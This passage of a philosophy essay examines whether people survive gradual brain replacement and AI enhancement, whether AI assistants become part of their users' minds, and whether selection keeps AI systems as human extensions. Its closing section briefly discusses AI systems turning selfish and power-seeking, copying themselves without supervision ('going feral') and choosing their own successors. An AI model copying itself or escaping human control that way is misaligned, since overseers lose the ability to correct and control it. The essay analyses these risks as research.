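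Not everyone will accept the comparison with ordinary biological turnover. Olson holds that an implant never becomes part of the organism, so he can agree that the agent survives ordinary turnover but deny that it survives the uploading.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers also answers an objection from Schneider and the philosopher Joseph Corabi. They argue that there must be a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the duplicate begins to exist, and that the person would then have to jump from the brain to the machine. Chalmers says that gradual uploading has no such moment. A complete working system exists throughout, first 99 percent biological and 1 percent silicon, then 98 and 2, and if the person moves at all, they move one neuron at a time.

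### When the new part behaves differently

Chalmers claims that partial uploads stay conscious only "as long as the new elements are functional duplicates of the elements they replace". Enhancements don't meet that condition because they are designed to function differently from what they replace.

Chalmers's argument against fading consciousness relied on a patient who acts and talks as before. Suppose instead that a memory implant lets someone recall every page they have ever read, and they report that remembering no longer feels like anything. This report is not paradoxical, because the patient has noticed a change and may be right about it. Another patient might find that their experience had become richer, and Chalmers's argument doesn't rule out either result. His conclusion that consciousness depends on how a system is organised is a reason for caution, because enhancement changes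 that organisation.

Engineers could do the work in two stages, as Moravec's surgeon does, by first replacing every part of the brain with a duplicate and then altering the artificial version. Chalmers's argument would cover the first stage. If it is sound, it shows that silicon is no obstacle to consciousness, but not which alterations are safe.

The identity argument also changes if the new parts are not duplicates. With duplicates, Dave has an entirely new brain after 100 months, but he has the same memories, wishes and habits, apart from the ordinary changes of eight years. If each operation also altered 1 percent of his psychology, the psychological changes would build up too.

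Chalmers briefly considers a mind that is enhanced until it has a wholly different cognitive architecture. He thinks it reasonable to hold that the original person survives if engineers overhaul one component at a time and there is "reasonable psychological continuity" between each stage and the one before. This comes close to endorsing premises 3 and 4 of the continuity argument. But his condition applies only to neighbouring stages and doesn't limit how much the last stage can differ from the first.

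Another of Chalmers's arguments applies more easily to enhancement. He argues that if consciousness is continuous from moment to moment, it forms a single stream, and a single stream belongs to a single person. A small improvement to someone's memory need not interrupt that stream. Sleep does interrupt it, though, and hardly anyone believes that people die every night, so an unbroken stream can't be necessary for survival. It may not be sufficient either, since he grants that one can perhaps conceive of a single stream with different subjects at its start and end. The argument is also about persons, so it leaves open whether someone with an improved memory still wants the same things.

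### How small losses add up

Identity is transitive, but psychological connectedness is not, as Reid's example of the forgetful general shows. Parfit's chains of psychological connectedness restore transitivity, because a chain from March to June and another from June to September form a chain from March to September.

In a hypothetical case, a person begins a long course of enhancement in January 2030. Each month, they lose 1 percent of their remaining direct links to their January mind, and none return. New memories, beliefs and aims replace the old ones, so the mind never becomes emptier. After *n* months, the share of the original links that remains is 0.99ⁿ. The last column of the table shows what happens if a fifth of the links are permanent and the others fade at 1 percent a month.

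| Time since January 2030 | Original links left, if all can fade | Original links left, if a fifth are permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99% | 99% |
| 1 year | 89% | 91% |
| 5 years 9 months (69 months) | just under 50% | 60% |
| 10 years | 30% | 44% |
| 20 years | 9% | 27% |
| 50 years | 0.2% | 20% |

A person who keeps 99 percent of their mind from one month to the next easily meets Parfit's threshold, which requires at least half of the usual psychological connections to hold from day to day. Their psychological continuity therefore never breaks, even though almost nothing of the original mind is left after fifty years.

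We can use the same numbers to show that direct connectedness is not transitive. Suppose that links formed later fade at the same rate, and that a person at one time is closely linked to the person at a later time if at least half the connections survive. The person at the start is then closely linked to the person at month 40, and the person at month 40 to the person at month 80, because 67 percent of connections survive each interval. But only 45 percent survive from the start to month 80, so the person at the start is not closely linked to the person at month 80.

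The calculation does not predict what enhancement would do, because it assumes that all links are equally important and equally likely to be lost, that the rate of loss is constant, and that losses are permanent. In real life, an old friend can bring back a memory that seemed lost, and a first language usually outlasts the memory of a particular lunch. If some links are permanent, it also matters which ones. A person whose deepest loyalties made up the permanent fifth might seem largely intact after fifty years, while someone who kept only grammar and the ability to swim would not.

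A person's approval of their own changes can drift in the same way. Each month they may examine the next proposed change and endorse it by their current standards. Someone who starts out unwilling to neglect their children could end up doing so through 120 small increases in working hours, each of which seemed reasonable by the standards they held after the previous one. As with Moravec's uploaded patient, accounts based on authorship and on goals disagree about whether this is still the same agent. It seems relevant whether the person could see where the steps were leading, because they may have approved each step without approving the overall result.

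### A series that ends in someone else

Parfit designed a series of cases, the combined spectrum, to show that small steps can lead from one person to a quite different one. In the version in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, surgeons replace 1 percent of your physical and psychological characteristics with those of the film star Greta Garbo in the first case, 2 percent in the next, and so on. The person in the last case has a body and mind like Garbo's. Parfit thought it "could not be clearer" that this person would not be you.

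Parfit combined physical and psychological change because a series with only one kind lets defenders of one account of identity say that you survive. If surgeons replace your matter but preserve your psychology, a believer in psychological accounts can say this. If they replace your psychology but leave your brain, a believer in physical accounts can. In the combined series, neither your brain nor your psychology remains at the end.

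Parfit's cases are alternatives, each a single operation on you as you are today. In the continuity argument, the operations happen one after another, with 1 percent of you replaced this month and another 1 percent the next. On Parfit's own psychological criterion, one operation that replaced everything would break the chain of strong connectedness, but a hundred monthly operations would not, so the patient who had them would survive and become someone like Garbo. Anyone who is sure that this final person is not you should therefore doubt that an unbroken chain is enough for survival.

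One response is that the series contains a sharp line that nobody could find. This would make sense if people had souls, which are either present or absent. Without souls, it is hard to see why the 47th step should be fatal if the 46th was harmless. A hidden line would also alarm anyone considering enhancement, because the fatal step would feel like all the others.

A less drastic response is that "same person" is vague, as "bald" is. The notes for Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy Fall 2023* (2023) explain that Parfit directed the series against the philosopher Bernard Williams, who held that questions about personal identity must have determinate answers. Whether the resulting person is you has a clear answer at either end of the series, but not when the person is half you and half Garbo. The notes leave the problem unresolved, however, because it is hard to imagine one's own survival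 being indeterminate. If you learn that someone will be in pain tomorrow, it seems either you will feel it or you won't.

If the vagueness response is right, premise 3 of the continuity argument fails. Every way of making "same person" precise puts a boundary between two neighbouring steps in the series. So it is false that you survive every step, even though nobody can identify the one you don't survive. Premise 4 is unaffected, because identity is transitive wherever the boundary is drawn.

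A defender of gradual enhancement might instead propose a speed limit, because new parts of a mind need time to settle in with the old ones. That would explain why a sudden change into Garbo is fatal, but it would not rule out surviving the same change at 1 percent a month, which takes eight years and four months. The defender then has to either accept that the slow patient survives or also limit the total amount of change.

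Parfit himself responded by denying that identity is what matters. If people should care about connectedness and continuity instead, they can know how much of each a future person will have without deciding whether that person is them. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) says that the divided-brain case supports the view that identity is not what matters, but not the view that identity can be indeterminate. Someone could accept the first view and reject the second. Parfit's response does not rescue the continuity argument as stated, because that argument concludes that the AI systems are the people who began the process. And if connectedness has value of its own, a person who has 30 percent of their connections left after ten years has lost something, even though continuity is unbroken.

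### Is slow replacement safer than copying?

Many people who would accept gradual replacement would refuse "scan-and-copy", in which technicians freeze, slice and scan a brain and use the data to build an artificial one. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) argue that this preference is a mistake. They stipulate that the two procedures produce the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. They compare both with an intermediate procedure, in which artificial neurons sit beside the natural ones until a switch makes them all take over at once.

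The intermediate procedure differs from scan-and-copy in how far the brain's functions move. Wiley and Koene point out that even when the replacement happens in place, each artificial neuron is some 10 to 100 microns from the natural one. Over a whole brain, these jumps add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. If short jumps are safe and long ones fatal, then either there is an exact distance at which a person dies, or there is a range of distances over which the replica is partly the original person and partly someone new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd when the replicas are physically identical.

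Wiley and Koene then apply the same reasoning to speed, which is the difference between the intermediate procedure and gradual replacement. Even gradual replacement would be fairly quick. To finish in 100 days, the robots would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day, a million. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a slightly faster rate should turn survival into death, and no way for anyone to detect that it had. They conclude that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy either both succeed or both fail, and they think both succeed.

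The argument from small steps looks like the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. Wiley and Koene reply that the paradox starts with endpoints everyone agrees are different, whereas the dispute here is about whether the endpoints differ at all. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't show that the endpoints are the same, because two things can differ even if there is no sharp cutoff between them.

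The best reply to them is one that Chalmers suggests to pessimists about instant uploading, which is that the intermediate stages may carry identity from one system to the next. If shipwrights replace a ship's planks one by one, it is natural to call the result the same ship, but an exact duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. History can matter even when it leaves no trace in the product. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and it is still a forgery. Chalmers warns that the question about the ship may be partly verbal, while the question about a person's survival seems to go deeper, so the comparison does not settle the matter.

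Enhancement also differs from the procedures that Wiley and Koene compare. They set practical considerations aside, but these matter for enhancement because a person who enhances slowly can use each new ability, notice what has gone wrong and stop, which a sudden enhancement does not allow. The two routes would therefore probably lead to different minds. This is a good reason to go slowly even if speed does not affect identity.

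Suppose one patient reaches a certain mind through ten years of enhancement, keeping 30 percent of their original psychological links, and another has an operation that produces exactly the same mind overnight. On Parfit's criterion, the slow patient survives but the overnight patient does not, because the operation leaves only 30 percent of the links in a single step and the threshold is half. Wiley and Koene could ask why speed should matter when the resulting minds are identical. A defender of Parfit's criterion could answer that both patients seem to remember the ten years, but only the slow patient lived through them. Anyone who finds that answer unconvincing has to treat the two patients alike, and then going slowly no longer explains how anyone survives so large a change.

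### How much of the pattern may change?

Kurzweil and many other advocates of enhancement share Moravec's view that a person is a pattern. Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, objects that this view does not specify how much of the pattern may change. Every theory of what a person is has to distinguish changes that a person survives from changes that remove something essential. The pattern view handles extreme cases easily, since tiny robots that maintain ageing cells are harmless and erasing someone's childhood memories is not. Schneider's harder cases include deleting a few bad chess habits, erasing a failed relationship, adding a memory chip to do better at law school, and gaining a new sense such as echolocation. Becoming superhumanly intelligent may involve many changes of this kind.

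Schneider also considers replacing neurons 1 percent at a time, and finds it absurd that some critical percentage should separate the person from a replica. She concludes that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view. This goes too far, because baldness has no critical number of hairs either, and that doesn't show anything wrong with the idea of baldness. Her demand for an account of which changes matter is harder to dismiss. *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), a Nautilus excerpt from her later book, warns that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Turner and Schneider likewise say that radical changes to memory or personality could break psychological continuity.

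The best reply is that growing up also changes nearly everything about a person. Between the ages of six and sixty, people replace most of their beliefs, ambitions and friends, and forget most of what happened to them when they were six. As Wiley and Koene observe, nobody thinks that children die to make way for the adults they become. A limit on total change strict enough to imply that enhanced humans are no longer the same agents might also imply that no adult was ever a child. Parfit's chain avoids that result because a person doesn't change too much on any single day.

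But biological accounts explain equally well why the child survives, because the same organism is alive at six and at sixty. So we can't infer from growing up that a psychological chain is enough once the organism is gone. Growing up also slows down in adulthood, whereas enhancement could continue indefinitely. Schneider suggests that the pattern view could allow changes that mimic the brain's natural changes. The child would then survive growing up, but this would be little help with a memory chip or a new sense, which brains don't naturally acquire.

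Growing up is also better evidence that persons survive gradual change than that agents do. A woman of sixty is the same person as the girl who wanted to be an acrobat, but she has no obligation to become one, and few of the girl's aims still direct what she does. If that is how an agent survives, it survives only in the weak sense that each stage helped shape the next.

*Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity* (Coseru, 2024) responds to Schneider by questioning the assumption that identity and change are incompatible. Coseru prefers to regard organisms as processes, for which change is normal. This removes the need for a permanent core, but a process can still end or give way to another, and we would have to say when that happens. His view also gives little support to the hope of becoming an AI system, because the processes he has in mind are living things that generate and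 regulate themselves, and he doubts that technology could replicate this.

Turner and Schneider advise people who think they may be their brains to let AI components supplement healthy brain tissue but not replace it. They also want regulators to require that buyers of brain enhancements learn about the dispute over identity, much as patients learn about the risks of a drug. Keeping the healthy tissue would protect the organism but, as they acknowledge, may not protect the person if the additions are too radical, since a device can transform what someone remembers, believes and wants without destroying any neurons.

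## When does an AI system become part of the person who uses it?

Turner and Schneider advise adding AI components to healthy brain tissue, which leaves open whether the additions would be parts of the person or only attachments. According to Premise 2 of the continuity argument, an extension becomes part of someone who uses it closely enough. If so, surgery may be unnecessary, because a phone could qualify as well as an implant. On Olson's account, neither could become part of a person, because people are animals and nothing inorganic can be part of an animal. The main argument for Premise 2 comes from the extended mind thesis, that things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind.

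### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address there and sets off too. Inga clearly believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If he had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have walked there instead, even if his brain were exactly the same.

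A natural objection is that Otto believed only that the notebook contained the address, and formed a belief about the museum when he read it. Clark replies in *Memento's Revenge* that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory held the address and then consulting it. That would be needlessly complicated, because she uses her memory without forming beliefs about it. After long practice, Otto uses his notebook just as directly.

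The general rule behind the example is the parity principle, under which something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does work that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside. Clark and Chalmers illustrate this with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 300 milliseconds to choose and press the button that turns a shape, and about 1,000 to turn it in imagination. Players also press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, which they would otherwise work out in imagination. An implant that turned shapes as fast as the button does would seem to be part of the player's mind, and Clark and Chalmers ask why it should matter whether the machinery is inside or outside the skull.

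The principle is less useful for enhancement. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) point out in *AI Extenders* that the comparison with inner processes fails when a device does something no brain could do. They still accept the extended mind thesis, because other philosophers have defended it without such comparisons.

Clark and Chalmers do not count everything that a person consults. They list four features of Otto's case:

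- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its contents would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts what he reads automatically.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since people may also pick up beliefs without noticing. Clark's later restatement keeps only the other three. By those three, an implant that rotates Tetris shapes counts as part of a person's mind, but a book in their home library doesn't. Mobile access to Google doesn't count either, because people don't trust what they find there as they trust their own memories. Other people usually don't count, although one partner in a very close couple might serve as the other's memory.

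The continuity argument requires that a part of someone's mind also be a part of the person, and Clark and Chalmers think it is. People's standing beliefs help make them who they are even when they aren't thinking about those beliefs, so if some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, part of Otto is there too. This fits Parfit's psychological account. If 300 of Otto's 1,000 direct connections to himself last week run through the notebook, burning it would cut 30 percent of them.

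Even if premise 2 is true, it shows only that an AI system can be part of a living person. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that the organism remains the core of the system: "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound." Otto could survive losing his notebook, but the notebook would not be Otto if he died. Clark and Chalmers also allow that conscious experience may depend only on the brain. The claim that an AI system could still be the person after the brain is gone needs the separate argument about replacing the brain in small steps.

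A defender could answer that the centre might move, since Clark described the organism as "currently the most active element," and an AI system might one day be more active. But the more central the AI system becomes, the more natural it is to describe the person as an extension of it. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* proposes that thinking centred in a machine can also extend into people. Someone in that position would be part of an AI system without being the system, just as Otto's notebook is not Otto.

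### Being connected and being a part

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of someone's mind from the fact that the two are closely connected. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy, and joke that on Clark's view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are tightly coupled to it and make it contract by releasing chemical signals, but nobody thinks they are part of the muscle. If someone kept a rock with them constantly and trusted it completely, the rock still wouldn't be part of their memory.

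Whether a thing is part of someone's mind depends, according to Adams and Aizawa, on the kind of process that goes on inside it. They propose that thinking involves states that, like brain states, have meaning without anyone having to agree on it. The ink in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on what written words mean. They also argue that brains process information in distinctive ways. For example, people recall the first and last items on a list better than the rest, and Otto's notebook shows no such pattern.

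Clark replies that a mind can use conventional symbols. For example, people solve problems by imagining overlapping circles, which stand for overlapping sets only by convention. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. We would count those pictures as part of a Martian's memory, so Clark sees no reason to treat the writing in Otto's notebook differently. As for the patterns in human memory, he expects brain processes to differ from one another as much as they differ from processes that run through a notebook.

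Adams and Aizawa answer that a convention can explain what circles on paper mean without explaining what an imagined circle means. A mental image of a car would not exist if nobody had invented cars, but that doesn't make its meaning a matter of convention. They also complain that Clark had not addressed the coupling-constitution fallacy. Clark responds directly in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he attributes much of the quarrel to misunderstanding and denies that the fallacy undermines his argument.

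Clark has the better case on the fallacy, because his argument never rested on connection alone. Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because its entries play the role of beliefs, and a rock holds no information that could play that role. But Adams and Aizawa are right that someone has to say which roles matter, and there is no agreed account of thinking to settle that question.

AI also changes what their argument supports. To show that devices work differently from brains, they noted that DVD players, phones and personal computers could not use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. AI systems now do all three. They may still do these things differently from brains, but critics can no longer cite the missing abilities as evidence. This doesn't straightforwardly help Clark. If an AI system does its own thinking, it passes the test that the pencil failed, but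 looks less like Otto's notebook and more like another person.

### An assistant that remembers its user

Suppose Nadia has used the same AI assistant every working day for two years. It keeps notes on her projects, her colleagues and her past decisions, and draws on them when she asks for help. By Clark and Chalmers's conditions, whether the assistant is part of her depends on what she uses it for.

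A user meets the condition of constant use if she rarely makes a relevant decision without the assistant. Most people don't rely on AI that heavily. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 31 percent of American adults said they interacted with AI several times a day. Even that is far less than Otto uses his notebook. Occasional outages would not matter, because Inga also loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk.

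Access is easy too. Typing a question is slower than remembering, but Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman whose biological memory has a slow connection to the rest of her brain, and say she still has beliefs. It also makes no difference whether Nadia could have remembered the answer herself. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider a version of Inga who has a good memory but uses a notebook anyway, and find no reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's.

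Automatic trust is harder to justify. If Nadia told the assistant a client's address last month and asks for it today, she can reasonably accept the answer without thinking, just as Otto would. If she asks whether to drop the client, she should examine the reply. Margondai and colleagues report that language models tested in 2024 usually expressed 80 to 100 percent confidence whether or not they were right. They argue that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly by accepting AI output automatically, and conclude that a language model, used well, is "consulted, not extended".

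This puts Clark and Chalmers's defenders in a difficult position, because Nadia can make the assistant part of her mind only by trusting it more than she should. They could relax the condition to require only well-judged trust. After all, a memory that someone doubts and double-checks is still theirs. But Nadia also has well-judged trust in her doctor, and the original condition was supposed to keep most other people out of her mind. Clark himself moved towards well-judged trust in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that building thinking systems out of brains and tools is basic to human nature and that generative AI continues the practice, but he also wants people to learn when to rely on it.

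The assistant differs from the notebook most clearly on the condition about past endorsement. Otto wrote every entry himself, but Nadia's assistant may also have inferred from her messages that she avoids conflict and recorded this without ever showing her. The note could shape its advice for months. Clark's shorter list drops this condition, but then it's hard to say why the note would be Nadia's belief about herself rather than the assistant's belief about her.

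### Where the comparison with a notebook fails

Smart, Clowes and Clark built a chatbot called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, about 980,000 words in all. When someone asks it a question, a separate program searches the publications for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. Smart and colleagues eventually decided that the model did not qualify as an extended system, though at first it seemed to be in Otto's position, with the publications as its notebook. One of their worries was that the model received the passages without requesting them, whereas Otto decides when to open his notebook.

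Many assistants that remember their users work similarly. Software selects notes about Nadia and adds them to the model's input, often without her asking. She then isn't consulting the notes herself, so they resemble a file that someone else keeps on her, and they may extend the assistant's memory, if anyone's, rather than hers.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something coupled to a person that improves their thinking, and whose whole benefit is lost when it is taken away. They write A[E] for a person A extended by E, and A + E for the two working as a team. Someone who sends a whole novel to a translation program and waits for the result has handed the work over. But someone who uses the program interactively, learns where it goes wrong and corrects it can produce better translations than the person or the program could alone, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold count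 this as extension. They say that the program's lack of autonomy is crucial, because otherwise the person and the program would be collaborating.

By this test, the same assistant can be an extension of its user in one task and a colleague in another. When Nadia uses it to rephrase a sentence she is writing, she controls the process throughout. When she asks it to plan a product launch and it works alone for hours, choosing what to investigate, she has delegated the job. As AI systems become able to do more without supervision, more of their work will be delegated in this way. The greatest gains in ability may therefore come from systems that are not extensions of their users.

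Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category between these cases. They call a process "midtended" when a person and a generative AI system produce something together and the process is neither wholly steered from within the person nor simply an extension of their thinking. If Nadia starts a sentence and accepts the ending that the assistant suggests, the thought may be partly hers. This category describes shared authorship well, but shared authorship does not by itself make the assistant part of Nadia, since two people who write a song together are still two people.

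Otto's notebook belongs to him alone, while the model behind Nadia's assistant serves millions of other people. The model could still be part of her, since two things can share a part, as two houses share a wall. But it contains nothing specific to Nadia. Her conversation and stored notes are specific to her, and they are closer to the threads and virtual instances that Beckmann and Butlin distinguish from the model. If anything in the system is part of Nadia, it is probably the conversation and notes. In that case, the model could become very powerful without her becoming powerful, and it could go on running after her death without any part of her surviving in it.

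The company that provides the assistant can change it overnight. Clark and Chalmers raised a small version of this problem by asking whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but left the question open. They said the mere possibility of tampering doesn't matter, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain too. But the company routinely changes Nadia's assistant. If the assistant is part of her, an update may be more like an operation on her than a new edition of a book. Clark and Chalmers accept this kind of consequence, writing that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person.

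### Part of the mind, part of the agent

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions that Clark and Chalmers answer together: whether a device is part of someone's thinking, and whether it is part of the agent who acts. Its example is a taxi driver who always follows her navigation app and would be almost lost without it. Her ability to do her job depends on the app, however we classify it. But whether the app is part of her as an agent depends on something more, such as whether she is in control or the app is manipulating her.

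Their other example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A hypothetical smartwatch detects the signs of an attack and reminds him to calm down, and he starts to behave better. He already wanted to behave well, so the watch helps him do what he had decided to do. If a company changed the watch so that it calmed him whenever he was about to complain about the company, the watch would be just as tightly connected to him and just as reliable, but it would serve the company's purposes instead of his.

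In *Surviving Cognitive Hybridization*, Facal applies a similar idea to brain implants that work with AI. He argues that a memory can be stored in any material as long as it functions as a memory. Beliefs and intentions require both an unbroken causal chain and the person's endorsement, for reasons that fit into a stable structure belonging to a single agent. If a person adopted an intention from an AI system without reflection, it would weaken the connection between their earlier and later selves.

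This conflicts with Clark and Chalmers, who require acceptance without reflection. One way to reconcile them is to require the reflection earlier. Otto doesn't reflect when he reads the address, but he did when he wrote it down. Similarly, a person who has thought about what to let an assistant remember and decide, and can change these rules, could then use it automatically and still be the author of what they do. Past endorsement, the condition that Clark later dropped, would then matter most for remaining the same agent.

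Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *AI as Part of Self* that AI systems now shape what people notice and which options they consider before conscious deliberation begins. They conclude that safety researchers should stop treating AI as an external agent to be controlled, and that the human and the AI should instead regulate each other as parts of one system. In support, they cite the biologist Michael Levin's idea that a self extends over the region a living system monitors and acts on, and that this region can grow. They also point out that people accept Spotify's yearly summaries of their listening as knowledge about themselves.

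These observations show that AI influences people deeply, but so do advertising and parents. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the bond by how much information a person's decisions carry about the AI's, and the reverse. But that number would also be high for a long-married couple, or for an employee who always obeys the boss, so it can't distinguish a part of someone from a partner or a boss. At one point they describe the task as keeping "heterogeneous cognitive agents" coordinated, which suggests two agents instead of one self. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework. Their proposal that humans and AI should keep each other in check may be good advice, but it doesn't depend on the AI being part of the self.

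### What people with implants report

Some people feel that a machine is part of them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) mentions a study of the companion chatbot Replika in which some users saw it as part of themselves or as a mirror. Others called it artificial and not a real human being.

*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people with epilepsy who had taken part in the first human trial of an implanted device that warned of seizures. Electrodes recorded brain activity, and software estimated how likely a seizure was, so that the person could take precautions. One woman came to feel that the device was part of her, and when it had to be removed, she felt that she had lost part of herself. Not everyone felt this way. Gilbert and colleagues found that the device gave some patients a stronger sense of self and control, but it also caused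 severe distress and a feeling of lost control.

Her device met three of Clark and Chalmers's conditions fairly well, because it was always there, easy to consult and, for her, trustworthy. But it didn't record anything she already believed. It provided information that people can't normally get from their own brains, so it was an enhancement in a narrow sense, although it only gave warnings and she decided what to do.

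Deep brain stimulation works differently, because it sends electrical pulses into the brain without giving the patient any information. Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017), in *I Miss Being Me*, interviewed 17 people who had received it for Parkinson's disease. Some felt estranged from themselves afterwards, and those whose illness had already made them feel alienated before the operation tended to feel more estranged. A device implanted in the brain can therefore make someone feel less like themselves, while one that only gives advice can have the opposite effect.

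Interviews with six and 17 people can't show how common these feelings are, and illness, relief and the loss of a helpful treatment also affect what patients say. The interviews are good evidence of what living with a device can be like, but weaker evidence about what is part of a person, because feelings of ownership can be wrong. In the rubber hand illusion, people come to feel within minutes that a fake hand is their own, and some stroke patients deny that their own arm belongs to them. The woman's grief shows that removing a device can do serious harm, whether or not the device was part of her.

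Current brain-computer interfaces are far from the mergers that Musk and Altman describe. Neuralink's implant lets a paralysed person move a cursor, but it doesn't supply beliefs, memories or plans. Merge Labs, which OpenAI helped to fund, announced the more ambitious research aim of reaching neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. AI already helps interfaces interpret noisy brain signals, and Gutoreva and colleagues point to systems that detect a person's brain state and feed this information back to help the person control their attention. The implants Facal discusses do much more than Neuralink's, because they take part in memory and deliberation.

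### Predicting a person

An AI system can also come close to someone by imitating them, as Moravec's glasses and the meta-self in Ngo's story do. Researchers have since built and tested simple versions of such systems.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then prompted a language model with each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. The models matched the participants' answers about 69 percent of the time. The paper's headline figure of 85 percent is 69 divided by 81, so it measures the models' accuracy relative to the participants' own consistency. Models given only basic facts such as age and sex scored about 71 percent on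 the same scale, so the interview added roughly 14 points.

Later tests of such "digital twins" were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng et al., 2025) reports 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The studies compared the answers of people in an American panel with those of twins built from detailed information each person had already provided. The correlation averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, and so accounted for only about 4 percent of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the humans'. The detailed information helped the twins rank people relative to one another, but did little to help them predict a particular person's exact answers.

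The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can match many survey answers because most people give the same answer, but those matches don't raise the correlation. The correlation is more informative for the continuity argument, since whatever makes someone a particular individual should show up in how they differ from other people. Both projects tested language models that are now old, and newer ones may predict individuals much better.

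Even perfect prediction would not make a model part of the person it predicts. A wife may know exactly what her husband will order in a restaurant, but her knowledge is part of her mind, not his. On Clark and Chalmers's view, it could become part of his if he stopped choosing for himself and relied on her to tell him what he likes. They make a similar suggestion about a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals. The difference would come from how the husband uses his wife's knowledge, which is equally accurate whether or not he relies on it.

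Digital Andy is a model of Clark in this sense. It can answer a stranger's questions about the extended mind while Clark is asleep, and nothing in Clark's life depends on the answers. If he consulted it constantly to find out what he thought, it would come closer to being part of him. Ngo's hero does this with his model, and both of them change as a result. Gutoreva and colleagues likewise expect digital twins that people use every day to shape the people they model. Such a twin's predictions could become more accurate because the person had started to follow them, so rising accuracy wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had learned more about the person.

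## Would selection keep AI systems as extensions of people?

The same assistant can be part of its user in one task and a separate worker in another, so it matters which role spreads. Premise 1 of the continuity argument is that people build and select AI systems as extensions of themselves. Selection is any process that keeps and copies some variants more than others. Users select when they renew one subscription and cancel another, and firms select when they choose which model to release. If these choices kept favouring systems that work as parts of people, the most capable AI systems might be enhanced people. But if they favoured systems that work without people, enhanced people could exist without being the successors.

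### Breeding AI to serve people

Dogs offer some support for premise 1. Breeders kept the animals that served them and killed or isolated the ones that attacked people, and most breeds became gentle and obedient. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development works in a similar way. They are answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who argued in 2023 that natural selection will make advanced AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Hendrycks argued that AI systems in a competitive market will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the differences.

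Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs also meet these conditions, which don't specify who does the selecting or what they select for. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that test AI systems are domesticated. People decided what to build and release after GPT-4. GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems with "even a slight edge in serving us better" to multiply over the generations.

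Competition between firms need not undo this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish carriers for accidents. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane and that engineers understand it less well. But plant breeders also controlled selection for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked, even though a new variety of potato sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

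This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it gives premise 1 less support than it seems to, because something can be selected to serve people without being an extension of them. People bred a guide dog's ancestors to serve them, and the dog is still a different animal from its owner. Suppose an accountant can buy either a program that helps her finish a tax return in two hours or an agent that finishes it while she does something else. Both serve her, but if the returns are equally good, she will probably buy the agent. Her purchase then selects, in a small way, against the program that works as an extension of her.

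People could also lose control of the selection. An animal goes feral when it escapes human control and chooses its own mates, and an AI system would go feral if it started copying itself without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AI systems competing for resources would be dangerous. They are less worried about AI systems that plan their own improvement, because they think only blind selection tends to breed selfishness, and these systems would choose their successors with foresight. However, the AI systems would then set the criteria, and they might see no reason to include a human part in their successors.

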